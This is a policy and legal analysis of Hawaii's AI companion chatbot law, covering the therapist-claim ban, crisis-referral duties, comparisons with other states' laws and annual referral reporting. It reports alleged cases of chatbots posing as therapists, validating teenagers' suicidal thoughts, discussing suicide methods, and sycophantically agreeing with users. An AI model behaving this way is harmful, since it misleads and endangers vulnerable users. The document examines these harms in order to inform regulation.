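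The last step in the argument is that people in distress are the least able to check a claim. The State Council on Mental Health made a similar point about young people whose judgment changes as suicidal thoughts worsen. In testimony, Hartsock added a social reason from the APA's November 2025 health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps. According to the advisory, some young people may use these tools as their "only private or psychologically safe outlet" because of stigma, unsafe homes or a lack of trusted adults. A teenager in that position has nobody to ask whether to believe the companion.

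The APA also warned that chatbots had encouraged self-harm, eating disorders and delusional thinking in vulnerable people. The advisory deserves weight as the judgment of a professional body, though psychologists also have an interest in who may claim to do their work. It is stronger evidence that chatbots can harm vulnerable people than that a chatbot's claim to be a therapist makes the harm worse.

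Some misled users think the companion is a human therapist, and the Act's separate requirement to disclose that it is AI already helps them. Others know it is an AI but believe that experts designed and approved it to treat depression. The ban is most useful to this second group, because the disclosure doesn't correct their belief and they have no license to look up. The Act's awkward words "designed to provide" also make more sense when applied to these users, because they are wrong about what the product is for.

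### The death lawsuits

Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers were part of the background to the bill. Coffield cited both in testimony, and Brestovansky (2026) cited them in a local news report, *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees*.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that a chatbot had contributed to his death. Her complaint also accused Character.AI of programming its chatbots to pass as a licensed psychotherapist, which neither Coffield nor Brestovansky mentioned. A federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026. Brestovansky reported as fact that the chatbot had encouraged Setzer's suicidal thoughts, but no court decided whether it had, whether it caused his death, or whether a false claim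 to be a therapist played any part.

The other case concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and repeatedly validated his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI later introduced parental controls. The parents' claims were still allegations when Coffield testified in March 2026, and Coffield mentioned no ruling or settlement.

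The lawsuits help explain why lawmakers wanted crisis protocols, but they are weaker support for the therapist-claim ban. As Coffield and Brestovansky described it, the California case is about what ChatGPT, a general assistant, told a suicidal teenager, not any credential it claimed. The ban would not have changed those replies, even if ChatGPT were an AI companion under the Act. The Florida complaint is more relevant because it alleged that the chatbot posed as a therapist, but the case settled, so that allegation was never tested at trial.

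### What chatbots may offer people who need help

Most young people in the survey were satisfied with the advice they got, and feeling heard is worth something to someone with nobody else to talk to. But users can't always tell whether advice is good. A teenager who has decided that all their friends hate them may find a chatbot very helpful because it agrees with everything they say. The Office of Consumer Protection told lawmakers that this tendency to flatter and agree, known as sycophancy, "is a real risk".

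Trials are better evidence of whether a chatbot helps than user satisfaction is. The State Council on Mental Health told the House on March 18 that some research suggests limited benefits from certain mental health chatbots, particularly for mild to moderate distress or as a supplement to other support. It also warned that chatbots perform unevenly in a crisis and may be unsafe.

One of the stronger trials tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for treatment. Heinz and colleagues reported the results in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Among participants with depression, scores on the PHQ-9 depression form fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. The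 difference of about 3.5 points is a better estimate of the benefit than the 6.1-point drop, since some people improve without treatment.

Even that may overstate the benefit, because people on a waiting list know that they are missing out. Another app or ordinary support would have been harder to beat. The researchers also monitored Therabot's conversations, which most companion companies don't do, and the participants were adults. The result shows that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can help some people, but not that a romantic companion can treat depression once it is called a therapist.

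The shortage of human therapists makes these benefits more important. In March 2026, Hawaii lawmakers were considering a bill to join an interstate agreement that lets psychologists treat patients in other member states by video and during temporary visits. Kefalas (2026), in *Joining pyschology compact would benefit patients and providers*, argued on behalf of the Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, that joining would increase residents' access to mental health professionals. The Hawaii Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation (2026) also supported the bill and testified that its inmate patients asked for counseling and ongoing therapeutic relationships more than anything else.

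This testimony is evidence of unmet need, but it doesn't measure how many people go without care or where they live. It also supports a different remedy, video sessions with a licensed psychologist, who offers the training, confidentiality and accountability that a chatbot lacks. Until such sessions are available, someone on an island with few therapists may have no alternative to a chatbot except going without help.

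The ban takes little away from that person, because the companion can still listen, suggest ways to calm down and encourage the user to find a therapist. The main exception is a supervised chatbot that is designed for treatment and also counts as a companion, since the Act doesn't exempt true claims.

### Banning the claim or banning the practice

Other states have considered restricting AI therapy itself. Illinois has prohibited the use of AI chatbots in mental health therapy, according to Brestovansky. California's Senate Bill 903 would prohibit anyone from providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots in* (So, 2026) reported in August that the bill, then still pending,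 would also stop companies from marketing chatbots as therapists.

A Pennsylvania proposal, House Bill 1993, combines the two approaches. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the bill would ban statements that an AI system is a therapist or provides therapy, and would restrict what providers may program the system to do.

The table compares Hawaii's rule with a general ban on AI therapy not conducted by a licensed professional. The exact effect of a general ban depends on how the state defines therapy.

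| Situation | Ban on the claim, as in Hawaii | Ban on the practice |
|---|---|---|
| An operator programs a companion to say it is a licensed therapist | Forbidden | Forbidden if it offers or provides therapy |
| A companion leads nightly therapy sessions but never calls them that | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| A companion comforts a user after a death | Allowed | Depends on the definition of therapy |
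| A companion gives bad advice as a friend | Allowed by this rule | Allowed unless the advice counts as therapy |
| A psychologist has a patient use a tested AI tool between sessions | Allowed if the tool is not a companion | May be restricted |

Banning chatbots from practicing therapy does more to address the quality of help than banning them from claiming to be therapists. It could stop an untested chatbot from treating a serious eating disorder, whatever the chatbot calls itself. Under Hawaii's ban on the claim, the operator could delete the word "therapist" and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

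It is hard to decide where emotional support ends and therapy begins. A bill before the Colorado General Assembly defines "therapeutic communication" to include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in response to distress. The definition applies only to psychotherapy in a clinical or professional setting, which probably excludes an ordinary chat with a companion. Without that limit, it would cover what a good friend does, and almost every AI companion. But the limit could also exclude a companion that leads nightly therapy sessions, unless the operator's conduct were enough to make the setting professional.

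Broad rules can also get in the way of licensed professionals. The Vermont Psychological Association (2026) urged state lawmakers to reject several bills on AI and mental health care and to regulate developers and distributors instead of clinicians' use of technology. It wanted a narrower definition that excluded routine clinical tools. ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, supported the main aims of Colorado's bill but objected that it would limit therapists' ability to direct established patients to clinically validated AI tools between sessions. Both groups represent professionals who may want to use these tools, but their objection is reasonable, because a rule meant to keep therapists involved shouldn't stop them from using a tested product.

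The other side has professional interests too. The sponsors of California's bill include the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, whose members could lose clients to chatbots. Their safety concerns may still be valid, but lawmakers should ask what will happen to people who can't afford or reach these professionals.

Hawaii's approach is easier to enforce because the evidence is usually in the companion's replies. If a companion writes "I'm a licensed psychologist," the state can prove the claim with a screenshot, without having to prove that the rest of the conversation was therapy. The operator's role in causing the claim may still be disputed.

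Banning the claim also fits the current evidence better than banning all AI treatment would. Therabot's results are a reason to allow some AI treatment, but existing companions respond poorly to crises, which is a reason not to let them present themselves as clinicians. However, the ban doesn't improve the advice of companions that don't claim to be therapists, and most of the young people in the survey would need better advice.

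The choice matters most for users who won't or can't see a therapist. Hawaii's rule lets a companion keep helping them as long as it doesn't claim to offer professional care. A strict ban on practicing therapy would require the companion to stop at some point and send them to a person. That is better only if they go, and most of the reluctant visitors in the Dutch helpline experiment did not choose the helpline.

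## Meeting Hawaii's duties alongside those of other states

Few companies offer an AI companion in Hawaii alone, so most will want one crisis protocol that works in every state. Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 1, 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed the eleven states other than Hawaii in June, before Hawaii's governor signed SB 3001.

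The table compares Hawaii's Act with four of these laws. New York's rules took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). For California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), the table uses the text enacted in October 2025, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) both take effect on January 1, 2027.

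| State | What triggers the crisis duty | Must the operator prevent harmful content? | Must methods be evidence-based? | Rule on professional care | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | A prompt "regarding" suicidal ideation or self-harm | Not expressly, for suicide and self-harm | Yes, to measure suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm | No indicating that the companion is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care | The state |
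| California | A user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Yes | Yes, to measure suicidal ideation | None in SB 243, but a separate law covers claims about licensed professionals | Injured people |
| New York | A user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Not expressly | No, only "reasonable efforts" | None | The attorney general |
| Washington | A user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Yes, by reasonable measures | No, only "reasonable methods" | None | The attorney general and private parties |
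| Oregon | A user expresses suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | Yes | Yes, to detect such messages | For minors, reasonable measures against misrepresenting the companion's capabilities | Injured people |

### Products that other states cover

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion by the same three behaviors as Hawaii's law, in almost the same words. California and Washington have broader laws, which cover systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, even if they don't ask uninvited emotional questions. California also requires that the system be capable of meeting a user's social needs. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader still, since Tobey and colleagues report that they cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

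A company that stopped its companion from asking unprompted questions to avoid Hawaii's Act would probably still have duties in at least seven other states. A company offering a general assistant with memory is in much the same position.

Hawaii's Act is the only one of the twelve with no exceptions for business or other narrow uses, which makes it wider in that respect. An AI tutor that remembers its pupils, asks how they are feeling and talks with them about their families could count as an AI companion in Hawaii, while Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education.

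Doubts about who counts as an operator or a user in Hawaii also matter less to a national company. A dating site that licenses a finished companion might fall outside Hawaii's definition of an operator, but California, Oregon and Washington all cover whoever makes the companion available. New York and Washington count guests without an account as users. A company with a protocol for guests in those states would gain almost nothing by withholding it from guests in Hawaii.

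### The strictest rule on each point

An operator can satisfy all five laws with one protocol, but that protocol has to combine rules from several states. Meeting a stricter rule elsewhere does not excuse an operator from meeting Hawaii's, because subsection (h) makes the Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

Hawaii's Act has the widest trigger except that it doesn't mention eating disorders, which Washington's law covers. A protocol written only for Washington might not cover the woman asking about her brother's self-harm, because Washington's law concerns what users express about themselves. The operator needs Hawaii's trigger with eating disorders added.

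Oregon has the strictest referral rule. The companion must give the user contact information and a link for 988, and making "reasonable efforts" to do so is not enough. For users under 25, it may instead offer a youthline, where trained young people support their peers. Either referral would meet Hawaii's requirement.

Oregon also requires a plan for users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after the referral. The operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the companion intervenes further. One referral per episode is probably enough in Hawaii, but it isn't enough in Oregon. The law doesn't specify the next step. Asking about the user's safety might count, but a companion that drops the subject after one refusal would be hard to defend. Tests by Nepal and colleagues showed that an operator can't rely on a purchased model to persist. Colorado and Georgia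 also require escalation when the signs of crisis are repeated or severe.

California's rule on harmful content is the broadest. It requires operators to have a protocol to prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" from reaching the user. Read literally, this could include a sympathetic remark about how common suicidal thoughts are. But the same sentence requires a referral to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline, so lawmakers can't have wanted companions to avoid the subject altogether. Washington's narrower wording, which covers content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it, is a better guide to what a filter should catch.

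Such a filter would also serve the purpose of Hawaii's deleted prevention clause. It would not satisfy subsection (c)(5) of Hawaii's Act, which covers encouraging a user to seriously injure someone else. The other four laws have no equivalent. A filter built only for suicide and self-harm could miss a companion's praise for a user's plan to attack a classmate.

Washington has the strictest rule on AI companions posing as humans. Operators there must take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human in any conversation, including when a user asks. Following this rule should also satisfy Hawaii's (c)(4), which applies only during a crisis.

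The states' reminders for minors are easy to combine. Hawaii lets an operator choose between a permanent label and hourly messages that suggest a break and state that the conversation is artificial. A national operator should choose the messages and show the same notice at the start of each session, because Washington requires a notice to minors at the start and every hour. California and Oregon also require a break reminder every three hours, which Hawaii's label alone would not provide.

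Hawaii's measurement rule covers the most because it adds the risk of self-harm to suicidal ideation. California's SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", the same words as in Hawaii's Act, although Tobey and colleagues describe Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's with even an indirect reference to clinical practices. California's law puts the phrase in its section on annual reports, which suggests measurement across the whole service. Hawaii's Act puts it among the duties that protect users, which is another reason to think it concerns individuals there.

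Oregon's wording is clearer because it requires operators to use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal or self-harm thoughts in what a user writes. A detector that meets this standard would do most of what Hawaii requires. However, a yes-or-no flag may not count as "measuring" risk, so the operator should also record how severe the risk appears to be.

Hawaii has the strictest rule on professional care among the five companion laws. New York's law has no section on the subject, according to the contents page of the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025). Oregon's rule applies only to misrepresentations made to minors, so unlike Hawaii's, it would not stop a companion from truthfully saying that it was built to treat depression. Oregon has a separate law against AI posing as a human, particularly a nurse, according to JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes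 Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI*.

California's Assembly Bill 489 (AB 489) bars developers and deployers from stating or implying that a licensed health care professional is providing the AI's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. This rule only partly overlaps with Hawaii's ban on therapist claims. "I'm a licensed cardiologist" would breach California's rule but not Hawaii's. "I'm an AI designed to provide professional therapy" clearly breaches Hawaii's ban, but an operator could argue that it complies with California's rule because it implies nothing about a licensed human. A national operator should prohibit both kinds of claim.

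The cost of a violation also differs by state. In California and Oregon, injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington allows suits by both the attorney general and private parties, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, but the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* sets civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so an operator that had no protocol for 30 days could face up to $450,000.

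On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, which adds age verification to California's rules and requires operators to assess risks to children, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Operators must also submit to independent child safety audits. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, and their parents can sue on their behalf, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

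If a company checks ages nationwide to comply with California's law, it will know which of its Hawaii users are children and will owe them the Act's extra protections for minors. Some Hawaii residents may therefore face age checks, even though the state's lawmakers wanted to avoid requiring companies to collect identity documents.

### Laws against AI therapy

Besides the companion laws, at least eight state laws deal only with chatbots designed for mental health or presented as able to provide mental health care. Tobey and colleagues list Nevada, Utah and Illinois as the first three, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont.

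The first three states took different approaches. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Nevada prohibits AI systems programmed to do the work of a mental health professional, and it also prohibits claiming that a system can provide such care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' data.

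California's Senate Bill 903 (SB 903) would have followed Illinois. The final bill would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy through a companion chatbot or claiming that the chatbot "is a therapist or provides therapy". According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*, it would also have barred professionals from letting AI interact with clients independently and required a licensed professional to review any treatment plan the AI produced.

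Supporters of California's SB 903 cited the shortage of therapists as a reason the bill was urgent. In the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, the bill's sponsor noted that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers and that more people are turning to chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) warned of overreliance on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight.

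The Senate passed the final bill 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). He did sign Assembly Bill 1979, as The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports. This law stops health care providers from letting AI do clinical work that requires a license on its own. A California clinic therefore can't let a chatbot conduct therapy alone, but a companion company that isn't a health care provider may be able to offer much the same conversation if it avoids claims about licensed professionals and follows the companion law.

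A product can be lawful under one kind of law and not the other. For example, a chatbot might call itself a therapy program and lead users through weekly worksheets for depression, but remember nothing and never ask about anything else. It wouldn't be an AI companion in Hawaii, so Act 248 wouldn't apply. In Illinois, offering it without a licensed professional would probably be illegal. Even SB 903 might not have covered it, because that bill's ban on offering therapy applied to companion chatbots.

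Conversely, a state has no reason to apply a law against AI therapy to a romantic companion that never mentions mental health. But if that companion has no crisis protocol, it violates the companion laws of Hawaii, New York and California.

Meeting the states' different rules is hardest for a companion built to treat anxiety. Utah would let it describe that purpose if it met the state's conditions. Hawaii's Act, read literally, forbids the description, and Illinois may forbid the treatment itself. The company could change the companion's greeting for Hawaii, but for Illinois it would have to remove the treatment or have a licensed professional conduct it.

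The two kinds of law can overlap, as in Connecticut's companion law. Tobey and colleagues report that it bars companies from offering a companion to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion can offer mental health services, with narrow exceptions. A companion that led a 15-year-old through nightly treatment exercises without calling itself a therapist would comply with Hawaii's ban on therapist claims but could breach Connecticut's rule.

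### Shared wording and Google's role

Transformer compared the bill that became Hawaii's Act with bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska. All six were structured much like Oregon's law but differed from it in ways that favored companies. They limited the legal action that victims could take and had careful wording about when a company must treat a user as a child. All except Georgia's also exempted chatbots inside larger services.

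Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, called the bills part of a "well-documented playbook" in which lobbyists supply full bills and amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, had not seen a model bill but said that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

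Shared wording alone is weak evidence of who wrote a bill. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties group and a Brown University research center, analyzed 1,804 state and federal bills and reported that AI proposals often borrow language from one another. Democratic state lawmakers also exchange bill language in a private group chat, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). The bills' shared departures from Oregon's law are stronger evidence, because lawmakers in six states are unlikely to have made such similar changes by chance. Together with Google's support, these changes are good evidence that the industry influenced the bills, but weaker evidence that Google drafted them, since lawmakers in each state could have accepted similar requests separately.

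Google gave practical reasons for its requests in Hawaii, such as keeping ordinary product features out of the bill. Businesses have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous litigation. Bagchi thought Hawaii's rules for minors went too far, arguing that companies can't verify a user's age without invading privacy.

Critics said the bills were too weak. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that lawmakers would feel they had "fixed the problem" while children remained unprotected. Jaisimha warned that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce such laws alone and called the wording on minors a "technical loophole". By September, all six states except Arizona had AI companion laws, though Nebraska's came from a different bill. Hawaii removed the exemption for chatbots inside larger services but kept the wording on minors and the ban on private lawsuits.

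The crisis protocol in (c)(1) most clearly resembles text from elsewhere. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, proposed in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* a protocol for a "conversational AI service" to answer prompts about suicidal ideation by referring users to a suicide hotline, a crisis text line or another "appropriate crisis service". Hawaii's clause has almost the same wording, and earlier drafts of Hawaii's bill used nearly the same name for the chatbots they covered.

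The rule in (c)(4) is partly Hawaii's own, since Oregon's law kept the kind of broad rule for minors that Hawaii's original bill contained.

Oregon's law doesn't include the therapist-claim ban in (c)(3), but Tobey and colleagues describe similar bans in several of the other companion laws. An operator that follows only another state's ban could still break Hawaii's law if that ban covers only deliberate or explicit claims, as the first version of Hawaii's did.

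## Counting referrals and filing the annual report

From January 1, 2028, subsection (e) of Act 248 requires every operator to send an annual report to the Behavioral Health Administration, the part of Hawaii's Department of Health responsible for mental health and substance use services. The Hawaii State Legislature limited the report to three items:

1. the number of times the operator issued a crisis referral in the preceding calendar year;
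2. its protocols to detect, remove and respond to user prompts about suicidal ideation or self-harm;
3. its protocols to prohibit companion responses that promote suicidal ideation, suicidal actions or self-harm.

The first report will therefore cover 2027. The original bill would have started the reports a year earlier, but the first Senate committees delayed them, according to the committees' report (Hawaii State Legislature). Under the later drafts, the referral duty would have applied for only half of 2027. The Act instead took effect in July 2026, so the first count will cover a full year under the law.

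The Act doesn't specify a filing date or form. "Beginning January 1, 2028" could mean that the first report is due that day, immediately after the year it covers, or at any time in 2028. The second reading is more practical, but an operator gains little by waiting until December. The Department of Health does not appear to have issued any guidance by early December 2026. The Hawaii State Council on Mental Health's *2026 Legislation Summary as of May 1, 2026* (2026) notes only that the bill requires a report to the Behavioral Health Administration.

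### What goes into the report and what stays out

The report may not include "any identifiers or personal information about users". H.D. 3 defined "personal information" as it is defined in section 487N-1 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes. The Office of Consumer Protection had suggested that definition in testimony in the Hawaii State Legislature's March 24 file, while noting that it had called the definition too narrow for seven years. The conference committee then deleted the definition, so the phrase presumably has its ordinary meaning, which is probably wider. A report that quoted a user's message about a recent divorce in Hilo might identify that person without giving a name.

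A yearly total does not identify anyone. In testimony filed with that of the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General on March 4, the same office had proposed an explicit exception for summary statistics in these reports, but the Act does not include one and does not need it. The description of the protocols carries a greater risk of identifying users because a company might illustrate it with real conversations, so companies should use invented examples.

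The word "remove" in the second item is odd, since an operator has little reason to remove a user's message expressing suicidal thoughts. Hawaii's wording closely follows the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which calls for protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation by users. Subsection (c) of Hawaii's Act doesn't require an operator to remove any message, so an operator that removes none can report that.

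The third item is stranger, because no clause of the Act expressly requires these protocols now that the prevention duty is gone. California's law includes both the duty and the reporting requirement, but Hawaii kept only the reporting requirement.

The conference committee did fix one problem with the California wording, which refers to protocols that prohibit a response "about" suicidal ideation. Taken literally, that would include the crisis referral itself, so Hawaii's Act uses "promoting" instead.

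An operator with no prevention protocol could write "none" and comply with subsection (e). But the state could then use that signed admission to argue that the operator's whole crisis protocol is inadequate. Most companies will probably prefer to write a prevention protocol before they have to describe one, so this reporting requirement may achieve part of what the deleted clause was meant to do.

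### Six referrals, two or one

The Act doesn't define what counts as one referral when, for example, a user sends six messages about suicide, three in each of two sessions, and the companion shows a referral after each message.

| What the operator counts | One user | 150 such users |
|---|---|---|
| Each display of a referral | 6 | 900 |
| Each session with a referral | 2 | 300 |
| Each user who saw a referral | 1 | 150 |

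Counting displays fits the Act's wording best, because "the number of times an operator has issued" a referral includes, on its face, every display. Counting sessions is also sensible, since someone who sees the same hotline number three times in ten minutes has arguably received one referral. Counting users fits the text worst, although it would be the most informative for a health department.

An operator that counts displays must still decide what counts as one referral. A reply that names both 988 and Hawaii CARES could contain one referral or two, and a banner that stays on the screen for an hour could count once or many times. Hawaii's Act covers any crisis referral, so a novelist who gets one line about where to find help also adds to the total. California's law and Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 instead tie the count to users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

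A count of referrals displayed also depends on how often the companion repeats them after a user refuses help. Based on tests by Nepal and colleagues, a user who refused ten times would add about 11 referrals to an operator's report if the companion used Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only one or two if it used Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT show how much counts of users and messages can differ. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. For a service with 100,000 weekly users who each send 50 messages, those rates mean 150 users or 2,500 messages. The gap comes partly from the unit and partly from the wider criterion for messages. Two operators' counts could easily differ for the same reasons without either operator knowing it.

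An operator can't get the annual number of users who saw a referral by adding up weekly totals, because that would count some people more than once. If 150 users see a referral each week, the annual figure could be anywhere from 150, if they are the same people every week, to 7,800, if they are always different.

### Hawaii's users or everyone's

The Act leaves open whether the count of referrals covers all users or only those in Hawaii. Read literally, it covers all users, because the operator issued every referral, wherever the user was. But the Legislature's stated aim was to protect "the State's consumers", and only a count limited to Hawaii could help the state's health officials, so the narrower reading is more sensible, though not certain.

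An operator that issued 100,000 referrals nationwide might have issued about 400 in Hawaii, where about 0.4% of Americans live. If several states received national totals, anyone who added them together would count the same referrals several times.

Until the department settles the question, an operator could report both numbers, clearly labeled. Both fall under the first item, so the rule limiting the report to the listed information shouldn't prevent this.

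### What a high number means

A rise in referrals can mean that more users are in distress, that the detector has improved or that it raises more false alarms. The table uses the earlier service with 100,000 weekly users, 150 of whom show explicit signs of risk. The detector finds 90% of those 150 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each flagged user gets one referral.

| Change | At-risk users referred | Other users referred | Total in a week |
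|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Twice as many users are at risk | 270 | 997 | 1,267 |
| The detector finds every user at risk | 150 | 999 | 1,149 |
| The detector wrongly flags 2% instead of 1% | 135 | 1,997 | 2,132 |

If the number of users at risk doubles, the total number of referrals rises by only 12%, while an increase in the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% nearly doubles it. Officials who saw only the totals might suspect a mental health emergency when the operator had only changed its software.

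A low number isn't reassuring either. At the referral rates that Liao and colleagues found, Character.AI and Replika would refer about eight of 150 users with passive suicidal thoughts, and general chatbots would refer about 124. The reports for Character.AI and Replika would look better even though those products did worse at referring users. An operator worried about its total could also lower it by giving fewer referrals, which the Act should not encourage.

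To compare two operators, or one operator in two different years, the department would need:

- the unit and the geographic area of the count;
- the number of people who used the companion and the number of conversations they had;
- the number of different users who saw a referral;
- the share of flags that were right and the share of real cases that the detector missed, both from a sample that clinicians had labeled;
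- the date of any change to the detector or to the rule for showing a referral.

Under the Act, the annual report may include "only the information listed", which doesn't include the number of users. An operator can probably explain its counting rule, threshold and error rates as part of its detection protocol. The number of users is harder to fit under any of the three items, so the operator might have to publish it separately. The department could also ask for the number, but subsection (e) doesn't give the department a right to an answer.

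A California bill, summarized in LegiList's *AB 1988*, would instead require operators to document users' "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm themselves or others, and report them to the state each year. Operators would also document and report the 20-minute pauses that the chatbot must impose in some of these cases. Recording the two separately is a good idea because a gap between them could reveal missed responses, though the records would still omit any crisis that the operator failed to detect.

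### Why the health department gets the reports

Every version of the bill before the conference draft sent the reports to the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, which includes the Office of Consumer Protection. The conference committee chose the Behavioral Health Administration instead. The committee's report (Hawaii State Legislature) lists the change but gives no reason.

In its testimony, the consumer affairs department had not asked to give up the reports. On April 1, in a statement filed alongside one from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, it was still requesting $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. The Act appropriates no money for these positions. Lawmakers may have wanted to spare an office that said it lacked the staff, or to follow California, whose reports go to the Office of Suicide Prevention in its public health department,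 but both explanations are guesses.

Consumer investigators could have used the reports as leads. Tolentino, an enforcement attorney in the Office of Consumer Protection, told senators that a technologist would help the office evaluate technical evidence and draft targeted subpoenas. The technologist could learn from the reports which companies regard themselves as operators and what each claims its companion does. An investigator could then open an account and test the claim. If a company reported that its companion always answers a mention of suicide with a referral, but ten test conversations produced none, the office would have a promising case.

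The health department is better qualified to judge a protocol as a clinical document. It can tell whether decent evidence supports a detection method and whether the service named in a referral suits someone in crisis at 3 a.m. It could also compare referrals with calls to local crisis lines, although a rise in both would not prove that one caused the other.

The State Council on Mental Health, on which the deputy director for the Behavioral Health Administration sits ex officio, may also be interested in the referral count. Its *2025 Annual Report to the Governor and Legislature* lists "more complete mapping of mental health challenges and resources" as a goal. But a single number a year, with no breakdown by island, month or age, adds very little to that mapping.

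Having companies file with the health department would cause fewer problems if the department shared the reports with the consumer office. The Act neither requires nor forbids this. Failing to file is a violation, but without some arrangement, the health department will know which companies didn't file, while the consumer office, which could act on it, may not. The Act also doesn't tell the health department to review or publish the reports.

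### Reports in other states

No state appears to have published referral counts under an AI companion law yet. Most of the laws that Tobey and colleagues list do not take effect until 2027, and California's reporting duty starts that July. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the rules in California, Oregon and Washington side by side.

| State | Where the count goes | When | Will the public see it? |
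|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Behavioral Health Administration | Annually from January 1, 2028, with no set day | The Act doesn't require it |
| California | Office of Suicide Prevention | Annually from July 1, 2027, with no set day | Yes, the office must post the data |
| Oregon | The operator's public report online | By December 31 each year | Yes |
| Washington | The operator's website and app | No set day, for the preceding calendar year | Yes |

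Oregon's legislature, moving in the opposite direction from Hawaii's, amended its bill to put the reports on a public website instead of sending them to the Oregon Health Authority. Parents, journalists and researchers there will be able to read the reports, while Hawaii's operators may file theirs out of public view. A national company has little reason to keep its protocol secret in Hawaii, though, because the other three states require it to publish the details.

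The first figures from Washington and Oregon may be of little use. Washington's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires a count of the previous year's referrals, but Mondaq notes that it is unclear whether operators should include referrals from before that date. Oregon's first reports, due by the end of 2027, cover referrals "under" the law during 2026, when the law was not yet in effect, so an operator could arguably report zero. California's first reports should be more informative, since its referral duty applied throughout 2026.

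### Records to keep from January 2027

An operator can't reliably reconstruct these numbers after the year ends, so it should start logging referrals on January 1, 2027. Each entry should record the time, a coded user number, a session number, whether the user appeared to be in Hawaii, what prompted the referral and which service the companion named. With those entries, the operator can produce any of the three counts in the table of 150 users, whichever one the department eventually wants.

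Referrals are easy to log when the app displays a fixed crisis banner, but harder when the model writes the referral itself, which the Act also allows. The operator then has to search the companion's replies for hotline names and numbers and check a sample by hand, because a search for "988" will also find unrelated uses of the number, such as a page count.

The operator needs a written definition of a session, since some companions run one continuous chat. It might start a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and should apply that rule all year. It should also choose a time zone for the count. Many servers use Coordinated Universal Time, which is ten hours ahead of Hawaii, so they would date a referral made at 3 p.m. on December 31 in Honolulu to the next year.

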